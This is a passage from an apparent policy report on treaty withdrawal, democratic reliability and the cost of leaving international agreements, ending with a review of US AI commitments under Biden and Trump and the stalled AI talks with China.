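Hungary came much closer to leaving the International Criminal Court. Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal in April 2025 while receiving the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was under an arrest warrant from the court. Parliament approved it the next month by 134 votes to 37. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2025) recorded the notice on 2 June 2025, with the exit to take effect a year later. The withdrawal was lawful, but Hungary was still bound when Netanyahu visited, and the court's judges later found that it had broken its obligation to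 arrest him.

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, who had about seven weeks to stop Hungary's exit from the International Criminal Court. Parliament revoked the withdrawal on 27 May by 133 votes to 37, according to D&T's *Parliament Revokes Hungary's Withdrawal from ICC* (2026). Hungary notified the United Nations on 29 May, four days before it would have left. The Vienna Convention allows a state to cancel a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. The Gambia cancelled its own notice of withdrawal from the court in 2017, after its long-time ruler lost an election.

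Observers disagree about whether Hungary under Orbán was a democracy. The European Parliament declared in 2022 that it had become a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy", and *Taking Stock* (2026), written by a group of Hungarian diplomats and foreign policy experts and published by Népszava, describes an illiberal system that gradually dismantled the limits on its own power. Orbán's defenders point out that he won four elections in a row, and he gave up office when he lost the fifth. If Hungary was not a democracy, the withdrawal was not a democratic exit. Either way, the reversal depended on an election taking place before the notice period ended.

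### Courts and the power to leave

American judges have mostly avoided deciding whether a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. Courts in three other democracies have answered the question for their own governments, and each gave a different answer.

Daniel Turp, a Canadian law professor and former member of parliament, challenged the exit from Kyoto. He argued that the government could not ignore the 2007 law or the House of Commons' vote for ratification. In *Turp v. Canada* (2012) the Federal Court rejected his case. It held that the power to make and leave treaties belongs to the executive under the royal prerogative, the powers ministers exercise in the Crown's name. The court also found that the 2007 law had not removed that power and that the House's vote was only advisory.

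Britain has the same prerogative, but in *Miller* (2017) the Supreme Court ruled by 8 to 3 that ministers could not use it to start leaving the EU. Parliament had made EU law a source of rights in Britain through a 1972 act, and ministers could not remove those rights without another act. Parliament passed one within two months. Under the ruling, ministers can still leave treaties that are not a source of rights in domestic law. A British government could probably leave an agreement on AI restraint without asking Parliament, although any domestic law limiting AI companies would stay in force until Parliament repealed it.

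In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, after a dispute over its failure to arrest the visiting president of Sudan. The opposition Democratic Alliance sued, and in February 2017 the High Court held that the government needed Parliament's approval before giving notice, because the constitution requires that approval to bind the country to such a treaty. This is close to the "mirror image" rule that Harold Koh proposes for the United States.

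South Africa withdrew its notice on 7 March 2017. The governing party had a large majority and could have passed the exit through Parliament, but the government introduced a bill and later dropped it, and South Africa is still a member. In Britain, the need for legislation delayed the notice by only a few weeks because most members of Parliament felt bound by the referendum. Requiring legislative approval to leave seems to matter most where a government has not yet secured broad support for leaving.

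### What is democratic and what is American

The governments in these cases nearly always withdrew publicly and followed the treaty's exit rules. They left because of domestic politics as well as events abroad, and their partners could often see the exit coming years ahead. A parliament could also reject an agreement that its own government had signed. These features appear in both presidential and parliamentary countries, so they probably come with democracy, even if autocracies share some of them.

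The American pattern of leaving, returning and leaving again is harder to find in other democracies. Canada's Liberals did not return to Kyoto, Lithuania's Social Democrats completed their predecessors' exit, and Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising not to rejoin the EU. Partners can plan around a lasting departure more easily than around one that may reverse every four years, but those who want the departed country to rejoin have more reason to hope after an American exit than after a British one.

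Prime ministers and cabinets can also withdraw from an agreement on their own authority, as Harper and the Japanese cabinet did, but a prime minister needs the continuing support of parliament. Harper disliked Kyoto throughout his five years of minority government, when the opposition could have brought him down, and he gave notice seven months after winning a majority. He may have had other reasons for waiting, including the approaching end of the target period. An American president can withdraw even when the opposition controls both houses of Congress, which can remove him for it only by impeachment.

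Presidents in other countries have used similar freedom to withdraw. Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command in 1966. Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court in 2019 without asking the Senate, which had approved the treaty in 2011. Senators challenged the withdrawal, but the Philippine Supreme Court dismissed their case after it had taken effect. Turkey, another country whose democratic standing is disputed, is the closest comparison with Latvia. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced its withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention by decree one night in March 2021, and Turkey was out by July.

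Party systems also affect when democracies leave treaties. Where several parties share power, a government usually leaves only when most of them agree, as they did over landmines. The exit then follows a change that a partner can also observe, such as a Russian invasion. But one small coalition party can change sides without an election, as happened in Latvia. In the United States, by contrast, a small shift in votes can hand the decision to a party that already wants to leave. Canada and Britain, where two parties have usually alternated in government, fall in between.

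None of these countries was one of two main parties to an agreement with a military rival, as the United States was in the ABM Treaty. The five that left the landmine ban had no obligations to Russia under it, and nobody knows how a Finnish or Japanese government would treat a burdensome limit on its own forces that a rival was also observing. These countries' steadier record would do little to reassure China about an agreement made mainly with the United States.

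## Statistical studies: do democracies leave more and cheat less?

The last four sections described exits and refusals that made news. Such cases cannot show how often governments leave agreements, or whether democracies leave more often than autocracies. To answer both questions, political scientists have counted open exits fairly thoroughly, but they can count covert violations only when somebody uncovers them. Whether democracies cheat less is therefore much harder to test than whether they leave more.

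### How rare exit is

Members of the United Nations must register their treaties in a public series, which Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) used to trace who joined and left 2,579 multilateral treaties. From 1945 through 2010, states ratified these treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally, with other parties still bound, 572 times. That is about one exit for every 130 ratifications over the whole period, not per year. This ratio somewhat understates how often commitments end, because a country that ratified a treaty in 2005, for example, had only a few years to leave it before the data end.

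Bang-Jensen's 2022 dissertation, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, found more than 4,800 withdrawals in the same archive, over eight times as many as Schmidt. She covered a longer period, 1919 to 2019, but most of the difference comes from what each scholar counted. Schmidt began with 3,116 withdrawals and kept the 1,430 that states made between 1945 and 2010. He then removed more than half of those because states had coordinated them or because they followed from joining another agreement or organization. For example, members of the old world trade agreement left it as they entered the World Trade Organization, and a country that ratifies the main convention on child labour automatically leaves up to nine older ones.

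Even Schmidt's starting figure is about a third lower than Bang-Jensen's. He used only multilateral treaties, while her archive holds every registered treaty. Classification also involves judgment. The register has 187 labels for what a state did, and Schmidt set aside many entries as ambiguous. His 1,430 is close to the 1,547 that Helfer counted for a slightly shorter period, so the totals for postwar multilateral treaties are probably about right.

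Couveinhes Matsumoto (2022) objects in *Présentation La dénonciation des traités* that a purely formal count makes today's exits look like examples of a massive and continuous practice. The objection is fair, because a count gives a forgotten customs convention the same weight as a major arms control treaty. Sorting the exits by subject helps a little. The following table does this with Schmidt's figures for the first unilateral exit from each treaty. A treaty can appear under more than one subject.

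| Subject | Treaties | First unilateral exits | Exits per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4 |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 9 |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 12 |
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19 |

Bang-Jensen also found that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. This is only weak evidence that states would stay in a treaty limiting AI, because the nine security exits do not include the ones that most worry a rival. Schmidt left out bilateral treaties, because the register often does not show which side ended them, so the ABM and INF treaties are missing. His data also stop before the American exits from Open Skies and Paris. The register covers only treaties, so it would not have recorded the American withdrawal from the Iran deal either.

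### Which governments leave

The countries that leave the largest share of the treaties they take part in are often those most invested in international cooperation. Bang-Jensen names Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all democracies. European countries and former British settler colonies also leave at higher rates than countries elsewhere.

Many of these exits, however, are very different from leaving an arms control treaty. One of Bang-Jensen's main examples is a group of early twentieth-century labour conventions that restricted what work women could do, in the name of protecting them. Countries with strong rights for women and workers were more likely to leave these conventions, because they had come to disagree with the restrictions. She calls such exits "principled", and calls an exit "pragmatic" when a state leaves to escape the consequences of violating the treaty. Canada's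 exit from Kyoto looks pragmatic by that definition, since it spared Canada the penalty for missing its target. A rival should worry much more about pragmatic exits, so a country's overall exit rate is a poor guide to how it would treat a burdensome limit on AI.

Schmidt collected his data to study how countries treat a state that has left a treaty they share, and he does not compare democracies that leave with autocracies that leave. Scholars of international organisations have made that comparison but disagree about the result.

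Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members forced a country out. The other 387, up to 2022, were withdrawals. That is three or four a year worldwide, and the number has not been rising. About half of the countries that withdrew later returned to the same organisation. By some calculations, governments never carried out about 90% of their threats to leave. Populism and nationalism were not consistent causes. Countries were more likely to withdraw when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when they were losing power relative to others and expected to have less influence later.

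Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, found that more democratic countries were more likely to leave. They used 188 withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had recorded for 1945 to 2014, about one for every 860 years of a country's membership of an organisation. Their main estimate implies that a country at the top of their democracy scale, which runs from −10 to 10, was about 3.3 times as likely to withdraw in a given year as an otherwise similar country at the bottom. The margin of error is wide, from about 1.3 to 8.5 times, and withdrawal would be rare even at the highest figure.

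They also estimated the effect separately for the Cold War and the years after it. Judging by their size, the entries for democracy and policy disagreement seem to have been swapped in those results. If so, the link with democracy is positive in both periods but not statistically significant in either alone.

They think this is because voters blame democratic leaders when an organisation imposes an unwelcome policy. Countries were more than twice as likely to leave organisations that could bind them by majority vote, and this effect was stronger for democracies, especially where most of the other members were autocracies. A democracy might therefore find it particularly hard to stay in an AI agreement that gave such powers to a large international body. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal, so the effect is not established.

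One of Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's control variables relates more closely to the complaint about elections. It records whether a country's government had shifted between left, right and centre. Withdrawal was somewhat more common after such a shift, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from slightly fewer exits to nearly three times as many.

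A later paper, *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025), found little connection between democracy and exit. It studied membership from 1816 to 2023 and confirmed that countries generally belong to more organisations when they are more democratic, although this held mainly in the years after the Second World War and from the 1970s to the early 1990s. It also examined departures since 1900 in overlapping eleven-year periods. Countries that were becoming more democratic left more organisations in the early 1900s, but in most other periods the relationship was small or statistically insignificant.

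The two papers address different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild compared more democratic countries with less democratic ones, while Fairley and colleagues tested whether a country's departures changed as its own level of democracy changed. A long-established democracy that leaves organisations after every other election would hardly affect the second test, because its level of democracy barely changes.

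But this cannot be the whole explanation. Fairley and colleagues report that *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) also found no correlation between a country's level of democracy and its withdrawals. There have been only a few hundred withdrawals in a century, so modest changes in the cases or controls can change the result. None of these studies covers agreements without an organisation attached, such as the ABM Treaty.

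### Alliances as a test of reliability

Military alliances test reliability more directly than exit counts, because a war can show whether an ally keeps its word. The result depends heavily on what counts as a broken promise. An early study by Alan Sabrosky found that states honoured only 27% of alliances when war came. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell later read the treaties and found that many did not oblige a country to fight in the war that broke out. Measured against what each treaty required, states kept their alliance promises about three quarters of the time between 1816 and 1944.

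Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, studied which states broke their alliance promises over the same period. Autocracies were more likely to do so than democracies, and major powers more likely than minor ones. States were also more likely to break a promise if their power or political institutions had changed since they made it. The United States, the country that matters most here, is both a democracy, which lowers its predicted risk of breaking a promise, and a major power, which raises it.

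Her sample includes only alliances tested by war. Attackers may avoid countries whose allies look dependable. The alliances in her data would then be less reliable than alliances in general, and the comparison between democracies and autocracies could be biased in either direction.

Leeds and Burcu Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007) avoided part of this problem by including peacetime. It examined which bilateral alliances from 1816 to 1989 ended because a member broke the terms. As in the study of wartime promises, changes in a member's power or political institutions made such violations more likely. But a change of institutions here means something like a revolution or a move from dictatorship to democracy. An ordinary election that replaces one party with another does not count, so the finding offers little evidence about electoral turnover.

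Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) tested the effect of turnover more directly in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. For alliances between 1919 and 1989, they recorded when a new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous leader. Such a change made a violation more likely in autocracies but had no noticeable effect in democracies.

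This is the statistical result most favourable to democracies, because it concerns the event their critics fear. But democracies broke few alliances in the period, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The main parties in many democracies also agreed about their alliances for much of the period, as American parties did about NATO, but they have disagreed about recent arms control and climate agreements.

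These alliance studies also measure violations, which don't include lawful exits. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, he gave the year's notice that the treaty required, so by a strict legal measure the United States kept its word, even though Taiwan lost its ally. A democracy could have an excellent record in these studies and still leave its partners whenever a new government wanted to.

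Gartzke and Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion from Leeds in their 2004 article. They asked whether countries came to the aid of allies that were already fighting, and found that democracies were less reliable than other states. They argued that power in a democracy regularly passes between coalitions with different priorities, so the voters or legislators who supported an alliance may no longer be in the majority when the ally needs help. The disagreement may come partly from how reliability is measured. A country that promised only consultation or neutrality, and kept that promise, looks unreliable if the test is whether it fought, but not if the test is whether it did what the treaty required.

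Mattes (2012) asked how democratic reliability affects the leaders who make alliances. If later governments usually keep a democracy's promises, a leader who signs an alliance also binds successors who may want something else. She found that democracies tended to prefer pacts that required only consultation to pacts that required them to fight, which leaves later governments more choice.

Democracies may therefore keep more of their promises partly because they tend to avoid demanding ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties, but that many treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. A serious limit on AI would require a great deal, so democracies' record on the promises they did make is weak evidence of how they would behave under such a limit.

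### Covert violations

No comparable dataset exists for secret cheating across all treaties, and none could be complete. Governments announce withdrawals, but secret violations can be recorded only if they become known.

The share of secret violations that outsiders discover could easily differ between democracies and autocracies. Suppose democracies secretly break 10 of every 100 agreements and outsiders discover 8 of those violations, while autocracies secretly break 20 of every 100 and outsiders again discover only 8. The two would have identical records, although autocracies cheated twice as often. The bias could also favor democracies, since Western intelligence agencies search harder for violations by hostile autocracies than by allied democracies.

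An autocracy can hide even a very large treaty violation. After joining the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments understood its size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A researcher counting known violations in 1988 might have missed the programme or recorded it only as a suspicion.

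Nuclear inspections are perhaps the best available comparison, because the IAEA applies similar rules to many countries. Between 1991 and 2011, its board formally found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six were autocracies when they broke the rules. This supports the claim that democracies cheat less, but six cases is a small sample, and the board has not treated every violation the same way.

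South Korea is the main democratic counterexample. In 2000, more than a decade after the country became a democracy, scientists at a state research institute used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium without declaring it, and part of it reached 77%. The government later turned down inspectors' requests to visit the laser laboratory. It disclosed the experiments in August 2004, after accepting stricter inspection rules that would have made them hard to conceal, and also disclosed that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982, when the country was a dictatorship.

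The government said it had not known about the enrichment. If so, this was a violation by a state institute and not a deliberate government policy, although a partner relying on the treaty would have been deceived either way. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of breach. South Korea's openness in 2004 and the tiny quantities involved help explain this, but critics thought the board had been lenient with an American ally.

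Democracies have also cheated deliberately. Poland let the CIA hold and mistreat prisoners at a secret site in 2002 and 2003. Polish officials denied for years that the site had existed, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Poland had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2009, the Greek government told the European Union that Greece's budget deficit would be 3.7% of national income. A newly elected government revised the figure to 12.5% that October, and the final figure was higher.

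These cases suggest that democracies can keep a secret but may struggle to keep it for long. Journalists first reported the CIA's prisons in Eastern Europe in 2005. In Greece, the election helped expose the cheating because the new government had a strong motive to reveal what its predecessor had hidden. Regular changes of government may therefore make a democracy's promises less durable and its secret violations easier to discover. But secret violations can also come to light when a dictatorship falls, as in Romania, where the new government reported the old one's secret nuclear work.

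The size of an AI violation would affect how hard it was to detect. A forbidden training run in a large data centre would involve many employees and suppliers. In a democracy, some of them might talk to journalists or legislators. A small team refining an existing model might be as hard to detect as the South Korean experiment.

### Autocracies that left openly

Many autocracies have announced exits, which they would rarely do if they preferred cheating to leaving. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia left Open Skies. In 2023 Russia also completed its exit from the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban, citing the American failure to ratify the ban. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which left West Africa's main regional organisation after it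 suspended them following coups.

Democracies do not always follow the exit rules more carefully either. Only two of the 222 first exits that Schmidt studied broke the treaty's terms for leaving. In 2003, Britain left a European agreement on visas for refugees with four days' notice instead of the required three months. China left the International Rice Commission with no notice instead of the required six months. Schmidt cautions that the register probably misses many irregular exits, since a government that stops complying may never file anything. Russia's suspension of New START, for example, would not count as a withdrawal.

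A government may also cheat first and leave later, as North Korea did. An exit count would record only its departure, even though the secret violation harmed its partners more. If autocracies rarely leave agreements, exit data cannot show whether they comply or secretly break the agreements while remaining members.

To learn whether democracies leave because they cannot cheat, researchers would need to compare democracies and autocracies under the same treaty, with similar reasons to escape it and similar chances of being caught. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow come closest. Washington was the first to leave several of them, and Moscow committed the best-known secret violations, which fits the common claim. But these are only two countries, and they also differed in wealth, technology and military needs. For example, the United States led in missile defence, so it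 had more to gain than Russia from leaving the ABM Treaty, whatever its form of government.

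## What leaving costs: before-and-after studies and survey experiments

Helfer conjectured that leaving an agreement does little harm to a state's reputation if the state rarely leaves agreements and explains its reasons well. Later research suggests that leaving does harm the state, mainly in its relations with the agreement's remaining members.

### How treaty partners respond

If countries cooperate less with a state that has left a treaty, the cause may be earlier bad relations rather than the exit. Schmidt tried to separate these explanations by comparing countries' behaviour before and after an exit. He used only the first exit from each treaty, 222 in all, because one exit can prompt others, and members who expect further exits may change their behaviour in advance.

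For each exit, he compared members of the treaty with non-members that shared at least one other treaty with the leaver. He scored each country every year by counting the treaties it ratified that the leaver had already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so its score towards the United States was four. The score should fall if a country becomes less willing to cooperate with the leaver.

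Schmidt then used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a worldwide slowdown in treaty-making. He illustrates it with an invented example:

| | Average score before exit | Average score after exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
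| Non-members | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The members' score fell by 1.0, but the non-members' score also fell, by 0.5, even though the leaver had broken no treaty with them. The estimated effect of the exit is therefore the difference, −0.5.

The comparison works only if members' and non-members' cooperation with the leaver would have followed the same trend without the exit. To make this more likely, Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had cooperated with the leaver to a similar degree over the previous four years and had similar trade, power and levels of democracy. He also repeated the test with false exit dates, up to five years too early. Members' cooperation showed no consistent drop before the real announcement, so the exit probably caused the later decline.

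Over seven years, members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver than the comparison predicts, a figure given in both Schmidt's draft and the abstract of his published article. The yearly estimates ranged from 5.3% one year after the exit to 9.8% after four years. A typical treaty had about 25 members. Together they would have made 368 such ratifications over the seven years, but they made about 29 fewer, or roughly one fewer per member. Non-members did not significantly change their behaviour, which Schmidt also reports in his summary for the journal.

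Exits are public, so if they simply gave a state a bad reputation, non-members would have reacted too. Schmidt concludes that countries respond mainly to their own experience of a broken commitment. If so, a rival that was party to the broken agreement should become somewhat less cooperative, while one that only watched should behave much as before.

This doesn't mean that a non-member would trust the leaver with a demanding agreement. Many treaties require little trust, and a country risks almost nothing by joining a customs convention alongside an unreliable government. A non-member can also suffer from an exit, as China did when the United States left the ABM Treaty. And some treaties have hardly any non-members, as with the Paris Agreement, to which nearly every country, including China, belonged when the United States left.

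Exits from economic and security treaties, which tend to hurt partners directly, reduced cooperation on other subjects more than exits from environmental and human rights treaties did. Leaving an agreement to limit AI would also hurt a partner directly, so it might reduce cooperation on other subjects too. But few of the exits were from security treaties, so this result comes mostly from economic ones.

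Members reacted more strongly when a major power left. In the raw figures for those exits, even non-members cut back slightly. Leaving out any single country barely changed the overall result, but Schmidt gives no separate estimate for the United States. The penalty was smaller when he included all 572 unilateral exits. Perhaps partners react less to exits they expect. If so, a country known for leaving would face a smaller penalty for leaving again.

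The 7.9% figure is weak evidence about a Chinese-American treaty, because Schmidt's data exclude bilateral treaties and recent exits, and he found no statistically significant effect for treaties with fewer than 19 members.

### France and NATO in 1966

Schmidt's main case study is France's break with NATO's military arrangements in March 1966. He treats it as an exit from the alliance's status of forces agreement, which governs allied troops on one another's territory. Charles de Gaulle had said in February 1958, a few months before he returned to power, that he would quit NATO if he governed France, and in 1965 the alliance began preparing for France to leave. Even with this warning, the exit was expensive. NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the American defence secretary estimated that withdrawing US forces from France would cost between $175 million and $275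 million.

President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals "no matter what the temptation", but they were angry. When de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American troops must leave, Rusk asked whether this included the dead Americans in military cemeteries. In April, senior officials decided to press West Germany to propose terms that France would find unacceptable for keeping French troops there.

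NATO members began to ratify fewer treaties with France, relative to non-members, in 1966. Their cooperation had recovered by 1972, whereas in Schmidt's averages members were still cooperating less ten years after an exit. Many officials had believed they could wait for de Gaulle to leave office, and he resigned in 1969. But France did not return to NATO's military command until 2009. A new leader evidently restored ordinary cooperation much sooner than France restored its original commitment.

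Countries outside the alliance showed little sign of distrust. Schmidt searched two months of *The Japan Times* and found no statement by a Japanese official on the crisis. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. His statement is weak evidence that outsiders thought France reliable, since the Soviet Union had an interest in dividing NATO. A rival may welcome a country's exit from an opposing alliance and still be unwilling to depend on that country.

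### Treaty reform and international organisations

Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, found that after a state left a treaty, the remaining members reformed it more often but made fewer reforms to similar treaties with comparable memberships. The loss outweighed the gain. Helfer was right that exit can prompt renegotiation, but it seems to make other negotiations harder. If one side left a two-party treaty on AI, the other would have no one to reform it with.

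A government may win better terms just by threatening to leave an agreement. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recount that the administration won lower costs for the country and cancelled the exit before the waiting period ended. They add that governments avoid making such threats too often because other countries would stop believing them.

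*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) suggests that when a country leaves an international organisation, investors lose confidence in it, analysts rate it as politically riskier, and other states become less likely to sign treaties with it or elect it to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The average material loss was limited, though this was tested only for economic organisations. The analysts' reaction fits poorly with Schmidt's finding that only treaty members respond, because analysts are outsiders. However, professional risk analysts may notice exits that uninvolved governments ignore.

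A dominant power can avoid some of these consequences. The United States has a permanent seat on the Security Council, so it never has to stand for election to a temporary one. It has also left more international organisations since 1945 than any other country, yet it still finds enough governments willing to negotiate with it.

Organisations usually survive a member's exit, although the departure of a powerful state makes others more likely to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that the exit of a founding member can hasten an organisation's end, but that exits by economically powerful states seemed to help organisations survive, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back. Some institutions decay after an American exit while others prove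 resilient, and *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) tries to explain why.

### How voters react at home and abroad

Leaving an agreement may hurt a president abroad but win support at home. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested this in four survey experiments on Americans during Trump's first term. Two took place just before the 2020 election. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates whose policies and personal details varied at random, which let the researchers measure the effect of each detail separately. The researchers analysed answers from 1,824 people who passed attention checks. Compared with a candidate who wanted to stay in flawed international organisations, one who wanted to leave gained about 5 percentage points among Republicans but lost 6 to 10 among Democrats and 4 to 5 among independents.

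An experiment in late 2018 tested whether support for leaving depended on the reason given. Its 862 respondents read about an economic organisation that had disappointed the United States. Support for leaving was 12% among those who read no particular criticism and 25% among those who read that the organisation reduced American security, cost too much or worsened the effects of globalisation. Among Republicans, 42% wanted to leave, compared with 4% of Democrats.

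In 2020 another 2,826 people read a speech in which an imaginary candidate boasted of having taken the United States out of NATO and two other organisations. Support for the policy rose by about 6%, mainly among independents, when the candidate added that these organisations did not advance American interests. Some respondents instead read a deliberately dull reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. The effects of the two reasons differed significantly on only one of the four measures, so it is unclear whether the appeal to national interests persuaded people or almost any reason would have helped.

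These experiments suggest that a Republican president can leave an organisation without angering his own voters. Polls on Open Skies and the Iran deal showed much the same. But exit was not popular in general. In 2020, 65% of respondents preferred to remain in organisations that sometimes fall short. Asking people to choose between imaginary candidates also exaggerates how much attention voters pay to such issues in a real campaign.

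Leaving an agreement can also change what people think of it. *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026), by the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate, describes surveys in the United States and Argentina. In early January 2025, Americans read that experts thought their country was likely to leave the Paris Agreement, thought it was likely to stay, or considered the outcome uncertain. Those who read that it was likely to leave supported the agreement less, especially Republicans.

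The researchers questioned some of the same people again after Trump announced the exit, and support among Republicans had fallen by 9.3 points. Everyone had been exposed to the news by then, so the study could only compare answers over time, and other events in those weeks may have contributed to the drop. If the drop lasts, a successor who wants to rejoin will face more opposition than before the exit.

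In Argentina, some respondents read about the American exit and others about a possible Argentine one. News of the American exit slightly weakened respondents' concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on their support for the Paris Agreement or for international law. Those who read that Argentina might leave supported the agreement less. The first result is some reassurance that an American exit does not turn foreign publics against an agreement. It does not show that they still trust the United States, since Argentines could support the Paris Agreement while expecting nothing from the United States.

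### Distrust of a leader or of a country

If countries punish the leader who broke an agreement, as McGillivray and Smith proposed, cooperation should recover after a change of leader. Schmidt compared exits that were followed by a change of leader within six years with exits that were not. Cooperation fell by about as much in both groups, which suggests that partners blame the country and that France's recovery after de Gaulle was unusual.

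However, Schmidt counted every change of leader, including successors who agreed with the exit. A partner has little reason to forgive a country whose new leader also wants to stay out. Schmidt did not separately test successors who opposed the exit and offer to return, which is the case most relevant to the United States.

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth experimentally varied the leader and the country separately, partly with a scenario about a conflict between the United States and China. They found that countries had strong reputations and leaders had moderate ones. A leader's reputation mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision. They studied reputations for resolve, or willingness to stand firm in a dispute, which a government can have without keeping its treaties.

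If the same pattern holds for treaties, observers should blame the president for an American exit more than they blame the prime minister for a Canadian one, because the president can act against the legislature's wishes.

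## United States AI commitments across two administrations

The United States has never accepted a binding international limit on developing AI, so it has never withdrawn from one. Its promises since 2023 are weaker, and a new president can drop nearly all of them without giving notice. The transition from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025 therefore shows how much an election changes American AI policy when the law does little to preserve it.

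| Commitment | Legal form | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Presidential order to federal agencies | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political commitment | Never formally dropped |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Office in the Commerce Department | Renamed in June 2025, still testing models |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | Signed treaty | Not ratified |
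| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Understanding between presidents | Not tested |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Political commitment | Not yet working in mid-November 2026 |
| Human involvement in major military operations, November 2026 | Spoken understanding | No published text |

### What Biden promised

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not limit training. It was also domestic policy, so a later president could revoke it without breaking a promise to another country.

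Two days later, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to cooperate in identifying the risks. The declaration set no limits, so a government could hardly violate it and had little reason to withdraw. The same week, the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

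On 5 September 2024, the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that legally requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The parties need not apply it to national security, so it would do little to slow an AI race even if every country ratified it. American negotiators pushed to exclude private companies, and the resulting compromise lets each party decide how to deal with them. As with the Kyoto Protocol, other governments weakened the text to suit the United States, which then did not ratify it. Biden, who had four and a half months left in office, did not send the convention to the Senate, and Trump has not sent it either.

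### What changed under Trump

The clearest case of an election reversing American AI policy is the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a rule requiring AI companies to report regularly, so the order's main requirement ended before it was fully in place.

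The election explains less of the other changes than it seems to. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. But Britain also refused, complaining that the statement was vague about global governance and national security. The statement also covered the most dangerous risks less fully than the Bletchley Declaration had. A year later, in New Delhi, the Trump administration joined more than 80 governments, including China's, in endorsing another summit declaration.

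In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the new name as a break with regulation, but the office kept testing American models by agreement with their developers and also evaluated Chinese ones. Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier, without a change of government.

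### Talks with China, and a gap of two years

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

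Trump's election cannot explain the whole gap, because Biden was president for the first eight months of it. China was also willing to break off talks. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control consultations with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

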